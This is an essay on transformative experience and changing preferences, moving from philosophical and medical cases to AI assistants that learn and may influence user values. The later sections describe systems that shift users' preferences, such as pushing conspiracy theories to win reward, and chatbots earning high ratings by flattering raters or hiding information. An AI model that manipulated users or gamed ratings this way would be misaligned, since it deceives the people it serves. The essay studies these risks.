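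Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, gives a practical reason for treating the two men as one. She grants, for the sake of argument, that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. But a person has only one body to act with, and careers, friendships and marriages take years, so anyone who pursues them has to think of their later self as the one who will carry them on. In her words, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." This view fits a marriage better than the idea that the wife now lives with her husband's successor. But it doesn't settle what she should do about the land, because a single agent can change his plans and also take precautions against changing them.

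It would help her to ask why he has changed his mind. Suppose he has discovered that the estates carry huge debts, which would pass to the peasants with the land. Then he has learned something, and the young man would have wanted her to consent. But if he has simply come to enjoy being rich, his values have changed in the way the young man asked her to guard against.

Even then, part of the reason to keep the promise is that the peasants would benefit. Suppose instead that a greedy young man had made his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and then became generous in middle age. Few people would blame her for letting him give it away. The earlier self's ideals seem to matter more than the fact that he came first. The parent's yearly trip involves no such moral difference, so the sister has less reason to insist on it. She could remind the parent of the request and then let them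 stay at home.

### How healthy people imagine illness

The Russian's wife has at least known her husband both before and after he changed. People who decide for a seriously ill person often have to imagine a life they have never lived, and they tend to imagine it as worse than patients report.

*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared kidney-failure patients who depended on dialysis with healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. Participants recorded their mood on handheld computers for a week. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people expected them to be. Before the week began, participants had also estimated their mood in a typical week. These estimates averaged 0.78 for patients and 0.67 for healthy people, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational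 findings*, but the difference was not significant.

Healthy people fear few conditions more than the locked-in state, in which a fully conscious person can move little except their eyes. *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 19 Polish patients who were locked in because of ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Most answered by blinking or by looking at letters on a screen. They rated their lives from −5, as bad as the worst time of their lives, to +5, as good as the best. Eight gave negative ratings and eleven gave positive ones, including all five patients with no remaining physical function.

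Seventeen of the 19 patients were breathing through a tube in the windpipe, and all 17 would choose it again. Two patients had a clinically significant wish to die sooner, and about a quarter had clinically significant depression. Their caregivers, mostly close relatives, thought the patients were more depressed than they were. The caregivers also guessed lower quality-of-life ratings than the patients gave, but that difference was not statistically significant.

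These patients may not be typical. The team contacted 103 caregivers and heard back about only 25 patients. Everyone they interviewed had a caregiver at home, and people with ALS who refuse ventilation usually don't live long enough to take part in such a study. However, *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a larger survey in which 72% of 65 locked-in patients said they were happy and 7% wished for euthanasia. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, report that earlier studies also found that patients' quality of life was better than relatives and caregivers assumed.

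Researchers disagree about how general this gap is. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* describes one meta-analysis that found no significant difference between how patients and the public value states of health, and a later, more extensive one that did. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspect that most of the differences come from the way researchers measure these values.

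### Why patients' ratings may be higher

Where patients and healthy people really do value a condition differently, patients may know something that healthy people don't. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* suggests that healthy people who read a description of blindness may respond to the thought of going blind rather than of having been blind for years. They also tend to focus on what people lose to an illness and forget the parts of life it doesn't affect.

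Patients may also have come to value different things. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of whether patients or the public should assign values to health states, quotes Paul Menzel's suggestion that illness can lead people to a new idea of health that they consider more insightful.

Finally, patients may have lowered their standards. Menzel also describes people who tie their happiness to what they think they can achieve. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people form by adjusting to limited options. The usual illustration is the fox in Aesop's fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

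A hypothetical case shows how these explanations differ. An accident leaves a keen hillwalker unable to walk. Before the accident, their rating of their life depended 60% on being outdoors and 40% on the company of friends.

| | Outdoors | Company | Rating of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the accident** | 9 | 8 | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 = 8.6 |
| **What they would have predicted** | 1 | 3 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 |
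| **Afterwards, if they have only learned** | 1 | 8 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.8 |
| **Afterwards, if their values have also changed** | 1 | 8 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.6 |
| **Afterwards, if they have instead lowered their standards** | 6 | 8 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8 |

A walker who has only learned finds out that they enjoy their friends as much as ever. If their values have also changed, friendship matters more to them than it did and being outdoors matters less. If they have instead lowered their standards, they rate an hour by an open window a 6, when they would once have rated it a 1. Someone who hears only the final rating can hardly tell the last two cases apart.

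A relative who decides by the walker's old values should use 3.8. By those values, life after the accident is much better than the walker would have predicted, but still much worse than before. A relative who decides by the walker's present values should use 6.6 if those values have changed. It is less clear what to do with the 6.8, because the walker may really enjoy the window more than they once would have, or may only be using the numbers differently.

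Some evidence suggests that lower standards aren't the whole explanation. The Polish patients compared their lives with the best and worst times they could remember, which gave them less room to redefine a good life, although memories of good times may fade. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* accepts that patients sometimes use rating scales differently, but argues that this can't be the main reason for the gap. Patients also seem to adapt better to some problems than to others. In focus groups for *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, members of the public looked at how patients' ratings differed from the public's. One participant concluded that people adapt easily to being unable to do things, but find pain and depression harder to adapt to than outsiders think.

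The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects when people dismiss disabled people's testimony about their own lives as adaptive preference. To dismiss it, we would need an independent reason to think they have settled for something bad. We have such a reason when a badly underfed person says they need very little food. With disability, the reason is usually that non-disabled people are convinced a disabled life must be worse, which is the belief the testimony calls into question. People could use the same reasoning to dismiss the testimony of any minority whose members are content with who they are.

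Barnes is right that contentment alone is no evidence of lowered standards. We can accept this and still ask whether a particular person has settled for too little, for example because nobody offered them a wheelchair that could manage a hill. *Adaptation and illness severity* also cites a list of ways of adapting that includes denying the impairment, and a relative has less reason to rely on a rating that depends on denial. But a relative who suspects either problem should look for evidence of it rather than infer it from the patient's happiness.

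### Dementia and advance directives

Unlike the hillwalker, a person with advanced dementia often can't explain their new rating or argue about it. They may have signed an advance directive, a document specifying which treatments doctors should give or withhold once the person can no longer decide. The law doesn't consider such a person competent to change the directive, so somebody else has to decide whether to follow it.

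The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended following the earlier wishes. He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. She enjoyed her days, although she couldn't follow the books she read. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

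Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. In his view, Margo still has critical interests but can no longer form opinions about them, so her earlier opinions keep their authority. He allowed that there might be other reasons to treat her, but thought that treating her would violate her autonomy.

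The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser defended the interests of the present patient. People who sign directives often know little about what life with dementia will be like for them, and they can't reconsider once they find out. Many people also care less than Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape. Dresser thought carers should attend to the woman in front of them, who enjoys her life and would lose it if they followed her directive.

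Emily Walsh supports a similar conclusion by arguing that dementia is a transformative experience. On her view, the preferences it produces are legitimate and should carry moral weight, so we should be less confident in the authority of directives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if we regard Margo as a different person after the transformation, following the directive is like binding her to a stranger's preferences. But Walsh's conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, since Margo's later preferences can count even if she is still the same person.

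Whether Margo's case is more like learning or more like value change depends on why she signed her directive. If she refused treatment because she expected to be frightened and miserable, the directive rested on a false prediction. Margo may be unable to appreciate this, but her family can, and they have good reason to think that the woman who signed would want her to have the antibiotics. But she might have known that she would be cheerful and still refused treatment, because she couldn't bear the thought of ending her life unable to recognise her children. In that case her present happiness doesn't show that she made a mistake, and her family must choose between her earlier values and her present ones.

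Dementia also differs from most of the changes discussed so far. The Russian can defend his new outlook, whereas Margo may be unable even to understand the choice. A brain disease can change what someone wants without giving them any new insight, so preferences don't gain authority just because a transformative experience produced them. But Margo's enjoyment, like an infant's, matters even if she has no authority over her treatment. This seems a stronger reason to give her the antibiotics than the claim that she has formed new values.

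Pettigrew's weighted average could in principle combine Margo's earlier and present values. But he largely left the weights to the person deciding about their own life, and here the family would have to choose them for her. A directive that gives its reasons would help them more. For example, "no antibiotics, even if I seem happy" covers the case of a contented patient, which "no antibiotics" alone leaves unclear.

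### Consenting to a treatment that may change one's values

Some treatments may change a patient's values in the course of making the patient better. In psychedelic therapy, a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, with support from a therapist before, during and after the session. Patients may have experiences unlike any they have had before and care about different things afterwards.

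This raises a problem for informed consent, which requires patients to understand a treatment well enough to judge whether it suits their values. If nobody can know what a drug session is like without having one, patients seem to lack important information. If the session may also change the patient's values, it isn't clear which values the treatment has to suit.

Not knowing what the experience will be like is the smaller problem. Replying to a similar argument about abortion, a teacher of medical law writes on a BMJ blog that the law already accepts consent to organ donation and high-risk surgery despite profound uncertainty about what will follow. Patients can also learn how often a treatment helps people like them without knowing how it feels. Someone who has been severely depressed for ten years may reasonably decide that a good chance of recovery is worth an afternoon of very strange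 experiences.

The possible change in values needs separate attention. William Smith and Dominic Sisti propose an enhanced form of consent for psilocybin, in which clinicians tell patients that the drug may change them personally so that they can consider whether to risk it. For example, a devout patient might refuse if there were a real chance that the drug would alter their faith, even if they were sure they would be content afterwards.

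This seems better than refusing the treatment to everyone whose values it might change. Depression also affects what people want, and a patient who no longer cares about their friends may hope that treatment will make them care again. Hoping for that change doesn't mean agreeing to every other change the drug might cause, so a clinician should say which changes are common and which are merely possible.

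What a clinician tells a patient may also affect the treatment. Villiger argues that how people imagine an experience beforehand influences how they experience it, and that optimistic expectations tend to make it better. A therapist who describes the session as a spiritual awakening may therefore be influencing the patient's experience as well as informing them about it. To obtain consent honestly, the therapist could describe the range of experiences patients report, including sessions that were frightening or had no effect.

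Parfit's distinction between clouded judgement and a real change of mind applies here too. A patient might ask the therapist beforehand not to let them phone their estranged brother during the session, however much they want to. The therapist should honour that request while the drug is affecting the patient's judgement. But if the patient still wants to call him six months later and is thinking clearly, the earlier request is no reason to stop them.

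### Interfering before the choice

Friends and relatives often have a chance to intervene before someone changes. In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) asks when they may try to stop someone from having a transformative experience. In one of his cases, Adam is thinking of becoming a parent, and his brother Charlie is considering whether to try to talk him out of it.

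Akhlaghi rejects the view that Charlie may interfere if parenthood would be bad for Adam, because nobody can know beforehand what parenthood will be like for Adam, not even Charlie if he has children himself. It is also unclear whether Adam's present or future interests should decide the matter.

Akhlaghi proposes instead that people have a right to "revelatory autonomy", the right to decide for themselves whether to discover who they will become through a transformative choice. He bases this right on the value of shaping one's own life. Adam can control whether he finds out what kind of father he will be, even though he can't control the answer. The right belongs to the person who faces the choice now, so Charlie doesn't need to know anything about the later Adam to respect it. The right gives Charlie a duty not to interfere, and Akhlaghi counts even rational persuasion as interference.

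Other moral reasons can outweigh this duty, as they do if someone wants to go on a killing spree to find out what it would make them. The duty is also stronger for choices that are more likely to change a person's core preferences and identity, so interfering with someone's decision to go to university needs much more justification than interfering with their decision to try their first cheeseburger. Arguing with someone about their choice doesn't always violate the duty, but it can be disrespectful if it comes too early or too forcefully, or if the persuader claims to know what the experience would be like for the other person. Charlie could therefore tell Adam how tired and happy he has been since his daughter was born, but he shouldn't tell Adam that he would hate being a parent.

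Akhlaghi also thinks it is permissible to stop a friend from cutting off the lower half of their body to find out what that is like, because the amputation would do them gratuitous harm. But this is a judgement about how the experience would turn out for the friend. If we can make that judgement in an extreme case, it is hard to see why we could never make it in a less extreme one. Charlie might know, for example, that Adam has twice become seriously ill after going without sleep. He would then have a good reason to mention it, even without knowing how fatherhood would feel to Adam.

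Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, argue that there is no such right. They object that many transformative choices can't be the subject of such a right, and that it would protect many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. The would-be killer illustrates the first objection. He seems to have no right at all to go ahead, so it is odd to say that he has one which his victims' lives merely outweigh. But they agree with Akhlaghi that people are justified in interfering with transformative choices, even by argument, much less often than we usually think.

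People also press others to change. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, defends a matching right not to have transformative experiences. He describes Samuel, a seventeen-year-old who has enough credits to start university a year early. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by making him go instead of letting him finish school, even if going early would make him happier. He bases this right on the same value, shaping one's own life, which people can do by staying as they are as well as by changing.

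Silver accepts that morality may sometimes require a person to undergo such a change anyway, but thinks that demanding it can still wrong them. He gives the example of someone who is offered a job in a very different culture and expects their spouse to come too. The more the move would change the spouse, the less reasonable it is to expect them to go.

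## What an AI assistant should infer from choices made after an experience

An AI assistant that acts for the same person over several years can face a milder version of the problem that the young Russian gave his wife. Suppose Leila, an engineer, has an assistant that reads her email, manages her calendar and answers routine invitations. She never gave it a list of her preferences, so it estimates them from what she accepts and refuses. When she returns from nine months of parental leave, she turns down almost every evening event and asks the assistant to find her projects with less travel.

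The assistant has three years of records from before the leave and two months from after it. How it should use them depends partly on whether Leila has learned something or come to value different things.

### Assuming that preferences stay the same

Many systems that learn from choices rely on a formula called Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise. The formula assumes that people usually choose what they value most but sometimes slip. For a choice between accepting and refusing an invitation, it comes to

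ln(chance of accepting / chance of refusing) = β × (utility of accepting − utility of refusing)

where β represents how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random.

Suppose that β is 1 and that Leila accepted 90 of 100 evening invitations before her leave. The formula then gives accepting a utility 2.2 higher than refusing. Since her return she has accepted 2 of 20, which makes the utility of accepting 2.2 lower. An assistant that assumes her preferences are fixed will pool the two periods, count 92 acceptances out of 120, and estimate that accepting is 1.2 higher. That estimate describes someone who mildly likes evening events, which wasn't true of Leila in either period. The assistant will keep accepting invitations for her, and she would have to refuse another 64 in a row before its estimate fell to zero.

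Giving more weight to recent choices would solve this problem, but it wouldn't explain the change. Leila may have discovered that evenings with her child are better than she expected, or she may have come to care less about her career. Or she may like evening events as much as ever but have nobody to look after the baby. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. An assistant has to add assumptions about one to learn the other.

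### Better-informed preferences and changed values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think designers can deal with some changes by aiming at informed preferences. If Leila has only learned something, the assistant can try to give her what she would want if she knew more. Designers could also have the assistant aim at what she would want if she thought harder about what she values.

This doesn't work for what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call genuine value change, which can come from drift, a deliberate choice or a transformative experience. In these cases, the later preferences are no better informed or more rational than the earlier ones. If Leila knew all the facts at both times and still wanted different things, the question of what she would want if she were informed has two answers.

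The assistant could satisfy whatever the user prefers at the moment, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system built to do this might shift her preferences in ways she wouldn't want. The assistant could instead average the preferences of her past, present and future selves, as Pettigrew proposes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that somebody would have to choose how much weight to give each self, and that averaging neglects the practical unity of a person's life, which Korsgaard emphasised.

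They propose that an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and treat the user's preferences as information it needs for that job. A good assistant doesn't assume that what someone wanted in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without claiming to know which is best. It also lets the person's values change through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them.

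This is a sensible way to think about Leila, since a good human secretary could manage her return to work without a theory of changing selves. But the proposal allows only "normatively acceptable" ways of changing, and in the hard cases it is unclear which ways are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that they can't give a definitive list of standards and think society will have to agree on one.

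### How much choices vary anyway

How much an assistant can infer from Leila's refusals depends partly on how often people reverse a choice when nothing important has happened to them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Moral Change or Noise*, using hypothetical decisions about kidney transplants. Participants saw pairs of patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including time on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add.

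Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the presentation so that participants wouldn't remember their earlier answers. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

When participants saw the same comparison again, they changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average. They were less consistent when more of the features conflicted. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models for the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were.

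The researchers then trained AI models to predict the choices. The predictions were least accurate for the 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 most stable participants. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, but that model made more errors for all groups. For the unstable group, predictions also tended to get worse as time passed after training, and this trend was statistically significant for three of the four sessions the researchers trained on.

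Some participants relied more and more on the one feature they considered most important. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues think an assistant should ignore a change caused by tiredness but follow one that reflects what people have worked out about their values. Both kinds of change produce the same choices, so they recommend also collecting people's reasons.

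The study can't show the effects of parenthood, since it lasted only days and its participants were members of the public answering questions about imaginary patients. It does suggest how much people's choices vary without any such experience. Even if Leila reversed a fifth of her choices for no lasting reason, she would have refused only about five of the 20 invitations, but she refused 18. Two refusals in her first week back would have been much weaker evidence.

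### When the assistant can change the user

Leila's assistant had no part in the changes during her leave. But an assistant that talks to someone every day may influence what they want, which creates a further problem if its designers train it to satisfy that person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation.

The analysis starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in AI. At each step the world is in a state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. Designers want a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total score. The reward function is supposed to represent what the user wants, and it never changes.

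Carroll and colleagues add the user's cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects how the user evaluates what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The model then gives the probability of moving to each new pair of states as

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which means the probability that the world moves to s′ and the user to θ′, given the present s and θ and the system's action a. An action can therefore change the user as well as the world, and the same action may earn one score from the user as they are and another from the user as they become. If no policy is best according to every reward function the user could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous".

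Because θ includes beliefs as well as preferences, the model doesn't separate learning from value change. Leila's leave would change her θ whether it taught her something or changed what she values.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later exposure at +100. Doing nothing always scores 0. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, two exposures total −100 + 100 = 0, the same as leaving him alone. Three total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so with three or more exposures, converting him scores higher than leaving him alone.

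### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what a system should maximise when the user can change. The table applies each definition to three steps of showing Bob conspiracy theories. A score above 0 means the system should show them.

| Notion | Whose values score each step | Score for influencing Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | The user's at that step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
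| **Final reward** | The user's at the end | 3 × 100 = 300 |
| **Initial reward** | The user's at the start | 3 × (−100) = −300 |
| **Natural shifts reward** | Those the user would have had at that step without the system | 3 × (−100) = −300 |
| **Constrained real-time reward** | The user's at that step, but the system must not alter how they develop | Not allowed |
| **Myopic reward** | The user's at present, looking only one step ahead | −100 |
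| **Privileged reward** | One set that the designers consider correct | −300 or 300 |
| **ParetoUD** | Every set the user could come to have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Not allowed |

Real-time reward and final reward both favour converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems which learn from clicks over long periods implicitly use real-time reward. They compare final reward to a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot can earn a high rating by giving a good answer, but also by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

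Initial reward protects Bob here only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him and would try to revive his interest if he lost it. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

A system that optimizes initial reward can also push people away from their present values. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to, and once he is a poet he will hate it. Going by his initial values, the system will make him a poet and keep him at it, although he then scores each step of that life at −10. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had left him alone.

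A myopic system can't plan to convert Bob for later rewards, but it also can't account for later harms. It may show someone clickbait because they will click on it now, even though this will make them trust its recommendations less. Privileged reward works if the designers pick the right values, but they have to know which values are right. Picking Derek's ambition would still make him miserable.

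The remaining two notions tend to be too cautious. Constrained real-time reward forbids any influence on how the user's values develop, so it would also rule out good influence, such as a therapy chatbot helping someone out of unhealthy habits of thought. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, does allow influence. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability: a policy must score at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the user could come to have. From the policies that pass, the system picks one that it couldn't improve under some of those reward functions without making it worse under others. However, doing nothing always passes, and is often the only policy that does.

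ParetoUD is too cautious about learning as well as about value change. Someone who believes that durian tastes like a dead rat will give a low score to being served it. Since θ includes that belief, the score counts against the offer, even if they would love the taste. A false belief can therefore stop the assistant from offering the experience that would correct it.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept systems that do very little or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Their deliberately simple examples show that each notion can fail, but don't show how often it would. They also point out that people's intuitions about the Bob example change when the story changes, even if the numbers stay the same. If we replace the conspiracy theories with a style of music that Bob has to get used to, the influence may even seem welcome.

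### Which kinds of influence are legitimate

Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. For Ammann, legitimacy depends largely on how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it, not on whether the new values are better. Someone who works at loving jazz until they do, like Callard's music student, has changed legitimately, while someone who comes to love jazz because a cult drugged and indoctrinated them has not. Someone who comes to love it because a recommender system fed them hundreds of jazz videos falls somewhere in between.

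Leila's case shows that being able to stop a change can't be a strict requirement. She chose to have a child, but after the birth she couldn't stop it from changing her priorities, and few people would call the result illegitimate. The requirement makes more sense for an assistant, which its user should be able to correct or switch off at any time.

Franklin and colleagues propose taking into account what people think about such changes. Besides higher-order preferences, people have "preference-change preferences" about how their preferences form. Leila might be glad to care less about promotion but still object if an assistant had caused the change by hiding job advertisements from her. An assistant could ask her in advance how she would feel about such influence, although her answer may change along with her other preferences.

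Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and suggest governing how preferences develop. They accept that assistants will influence their users, and want designers to limit that influence with five constraints. An assistant shouldn't set a person's immediate wants against their longer-term commitments. The person should be able to endorse the whole course of events at the end. Their preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast compared with a baseline, such as what would have happened with minimal intervention. Factual errors behind their preferences shouldn't grow. The less certain the assistant is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

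Together, these constraints work fairly well for the earlier examples. Conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, and Derek would end up rejecting his life as a poet. The constraints work less well for a change that involves no false beliefs and that the person later welcomes, as many parents do. Requiring endorsement at the end then has the same weakness as the "as judged by themselves" test, because the change itself can produce the endorsement. The main remaining safeguard is the limit on how far and how fast preferences may move. Kanwal and Tran don't say what that limit should be, and they acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable for someone with an addiction. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch, and nobody has yet shown that a working system could measure everything it requires.

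Other researchers are more worried about assistants that prevent change. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for representations of values that can capture how they change through growth, reflection and deliberation. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens without such representations. At each step, the assistant's picture of its user moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's actual values, and the user's values move a fraction w of the way towards those that best suit their circumstances. But the assistant also pulls the user's values a fraction α of the way back towards its picture, which is always somewhat out of date.

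If the circumstances change at a steady speed, and we ignore the influence of other people, the user ends up behind them by

(α + λ) / (λ × w)

steps. With the model's default values of 0.1 for both α and λ and 0.05 for w, that is 0.2 / 0.005 = 40 steps. If the assistant had no pull on the user, it would be 20. If the assistant still had its pull but updated its picture five times as fast, it would be 0.6 / 0.025 = 24.

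In simulations with 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, Tomašev and colleagues also found that users took longer to adapt to a sudden shock when their assistants had a stronger pull. Recovery was slowest when a strong pull came with slow updating. If Leila's assistant keeps recommending promotions because she wanted them three years ago, it may slow her adaptation too.

The simulations involved no real people, and success in them meant fitting in with one's surroundings. Tomašev and colleagues note that resisting social change may sometimes be morally necessary. Faster updating isn't always better either, since it would make an assistant follow Leila's passing moods more closely and serve Bob's new taste for conspiracy theories sooner.

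### Leila's requests and her earlier commitments

For most of what Leila asks today, the assistant doesn't need to know why she has changed. It should decline tonight's dinner whether she has learned that she prefers evenings at home or has come to value different things. The same is true of her request for less travel. If the reason is that she has no babysitter, she would also like the assistant to suggest lunch instead, but she can decide whether to accept.

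Her earlier commitments are harder for the assistant to handle. Suppose that before the birth, Leila enrolled in a two-year evening management course and told the assistant to refuse if she ever asked to withdraw because of the baby. She now makes that request. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in which Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food.

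If Leila gave the instruction only because she wrongly expected to be bored at home, the assistant can set it aside, as the parent's sister could with the yearly trip. But if she foresaw that she would be happy at home and stop caring about management, the assistant has a reason to remind her of what she said and why, and to ask her to think carefully before deciding. If she can't get her place back once she gives it up, and term doesn't start for six weeks, the assistant could also suggest waiting a few weeks.

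If she still wants to withdraw after that, the assistant should do it. Her judgement isn't clouded, whereas Alice's may be when she is hungry late at night, and software seems to have no right to hold a clear-thinking adult to a plan that mainly concerns her own life. The distinction therefore affects how the assistant should handle her request more than what it should finally do. As with an advance directive, it helps if the original instruction included a reason.

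Other people rely on a person's promises whether an experience has taught her something or changed her values. If Leila told a colleague that she would take over a site visit in March and no longer wants to, the assistant should help her find a replacement, not just remove the visit from her calendar.

### Steering someone towards an experience

Suppose that when Leila was still deciding whether to have a child, she was inclined not to, and the assistant's records showed that most users like her who became parents were later very glad of it.

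If those parents had learned only what having a child is like, showing Leila their reports would help her by her own standards, much as a trial evening would. But if parenthood had changed their values, her position would be like Bob's, with a low score now and high scores later. In either case, a system that maximised her real-time or final reward would push her towards having a child.

An assistant may well be able to push someone towards one option. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, 2025) ran an experiment with 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were each deciding between two options, such as graduate school and a job. Some talked to an AI-generated version of themselves 30 years older, with an aged face and a copy of their voice, who had supposedly lived with one of the options. Participants who met only one future self shifted towards the option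 it represented more often than a control group who just imagined the future. Those who met a future self for each option shifted in both directions. When the system added a third option of its own, more people chose it than in the control group.

The experiment measured what people said they would choose when asked straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether they acted on those choices or were better off. The future selves had no experience to report, because a language model had invented their memories. If a simulated future Leila praised motherhood, she would seem to be telling Leila what it is like, but would give her no evidence about it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call such characters simulations, not prophecies, and want designers to make that clear to users.

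Better predictions wouldn't remove the problem. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that an AI system may be able to estimate someone's chance of getting a job or succeeding in it, but can't settle what it will mean to become the person who lives that future. Ji borrows the word "opting" from Ullmann-Margalit, and worries that a score or a ranked list can make a big decision look like an ordinary one. Leila could still use the estimates in the way Pettigrew suggests. But the assistant should tell her that parents' priorities often change, as well as that most parents are satisfied. It should also present the case for staying childless as fully as the case for having a child, and leave the choice to her.

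### What Leila's choices say about other people

Assistants often learn about one user from the behavior of others. Franklin and colleagues describe collaborative filtering, a common method in recommender systems, which assumes that people who behaved similarly in the past have similar preferences. Suppose that Leila's colleague Tomas, who has no children, accepted the same kinds of invitations as she did before her leave. The system might then use her choices after the leave to predict his, and start showing him jobs with less travel.

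If Leila has only learned something, there is some sense in this. Perhaps she found out on leave that she had never enjoyed business travel and was only used to it. Tomas may be making the same mistake, and the assistant could mention that some people with his habits were happier after they cut back. But if having a child changed what she values, her new choices, like the recommendations of Paul's vampires, are a poor guide to what Tomas wants now.

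Leila's refusals look the same to the assistant in both cases, so it would have to ask her what changed. Kanwal and Tran point out that the way people ask about preferences can shape the answers, so the assistant's question shouldn't suggest an answer. If she says she had been wrong about travel, the assistant has a possible reason to raise the subject with Tomas. If she says she just wants to be at home with her daughter, it should not change Tomas's job recommendations.
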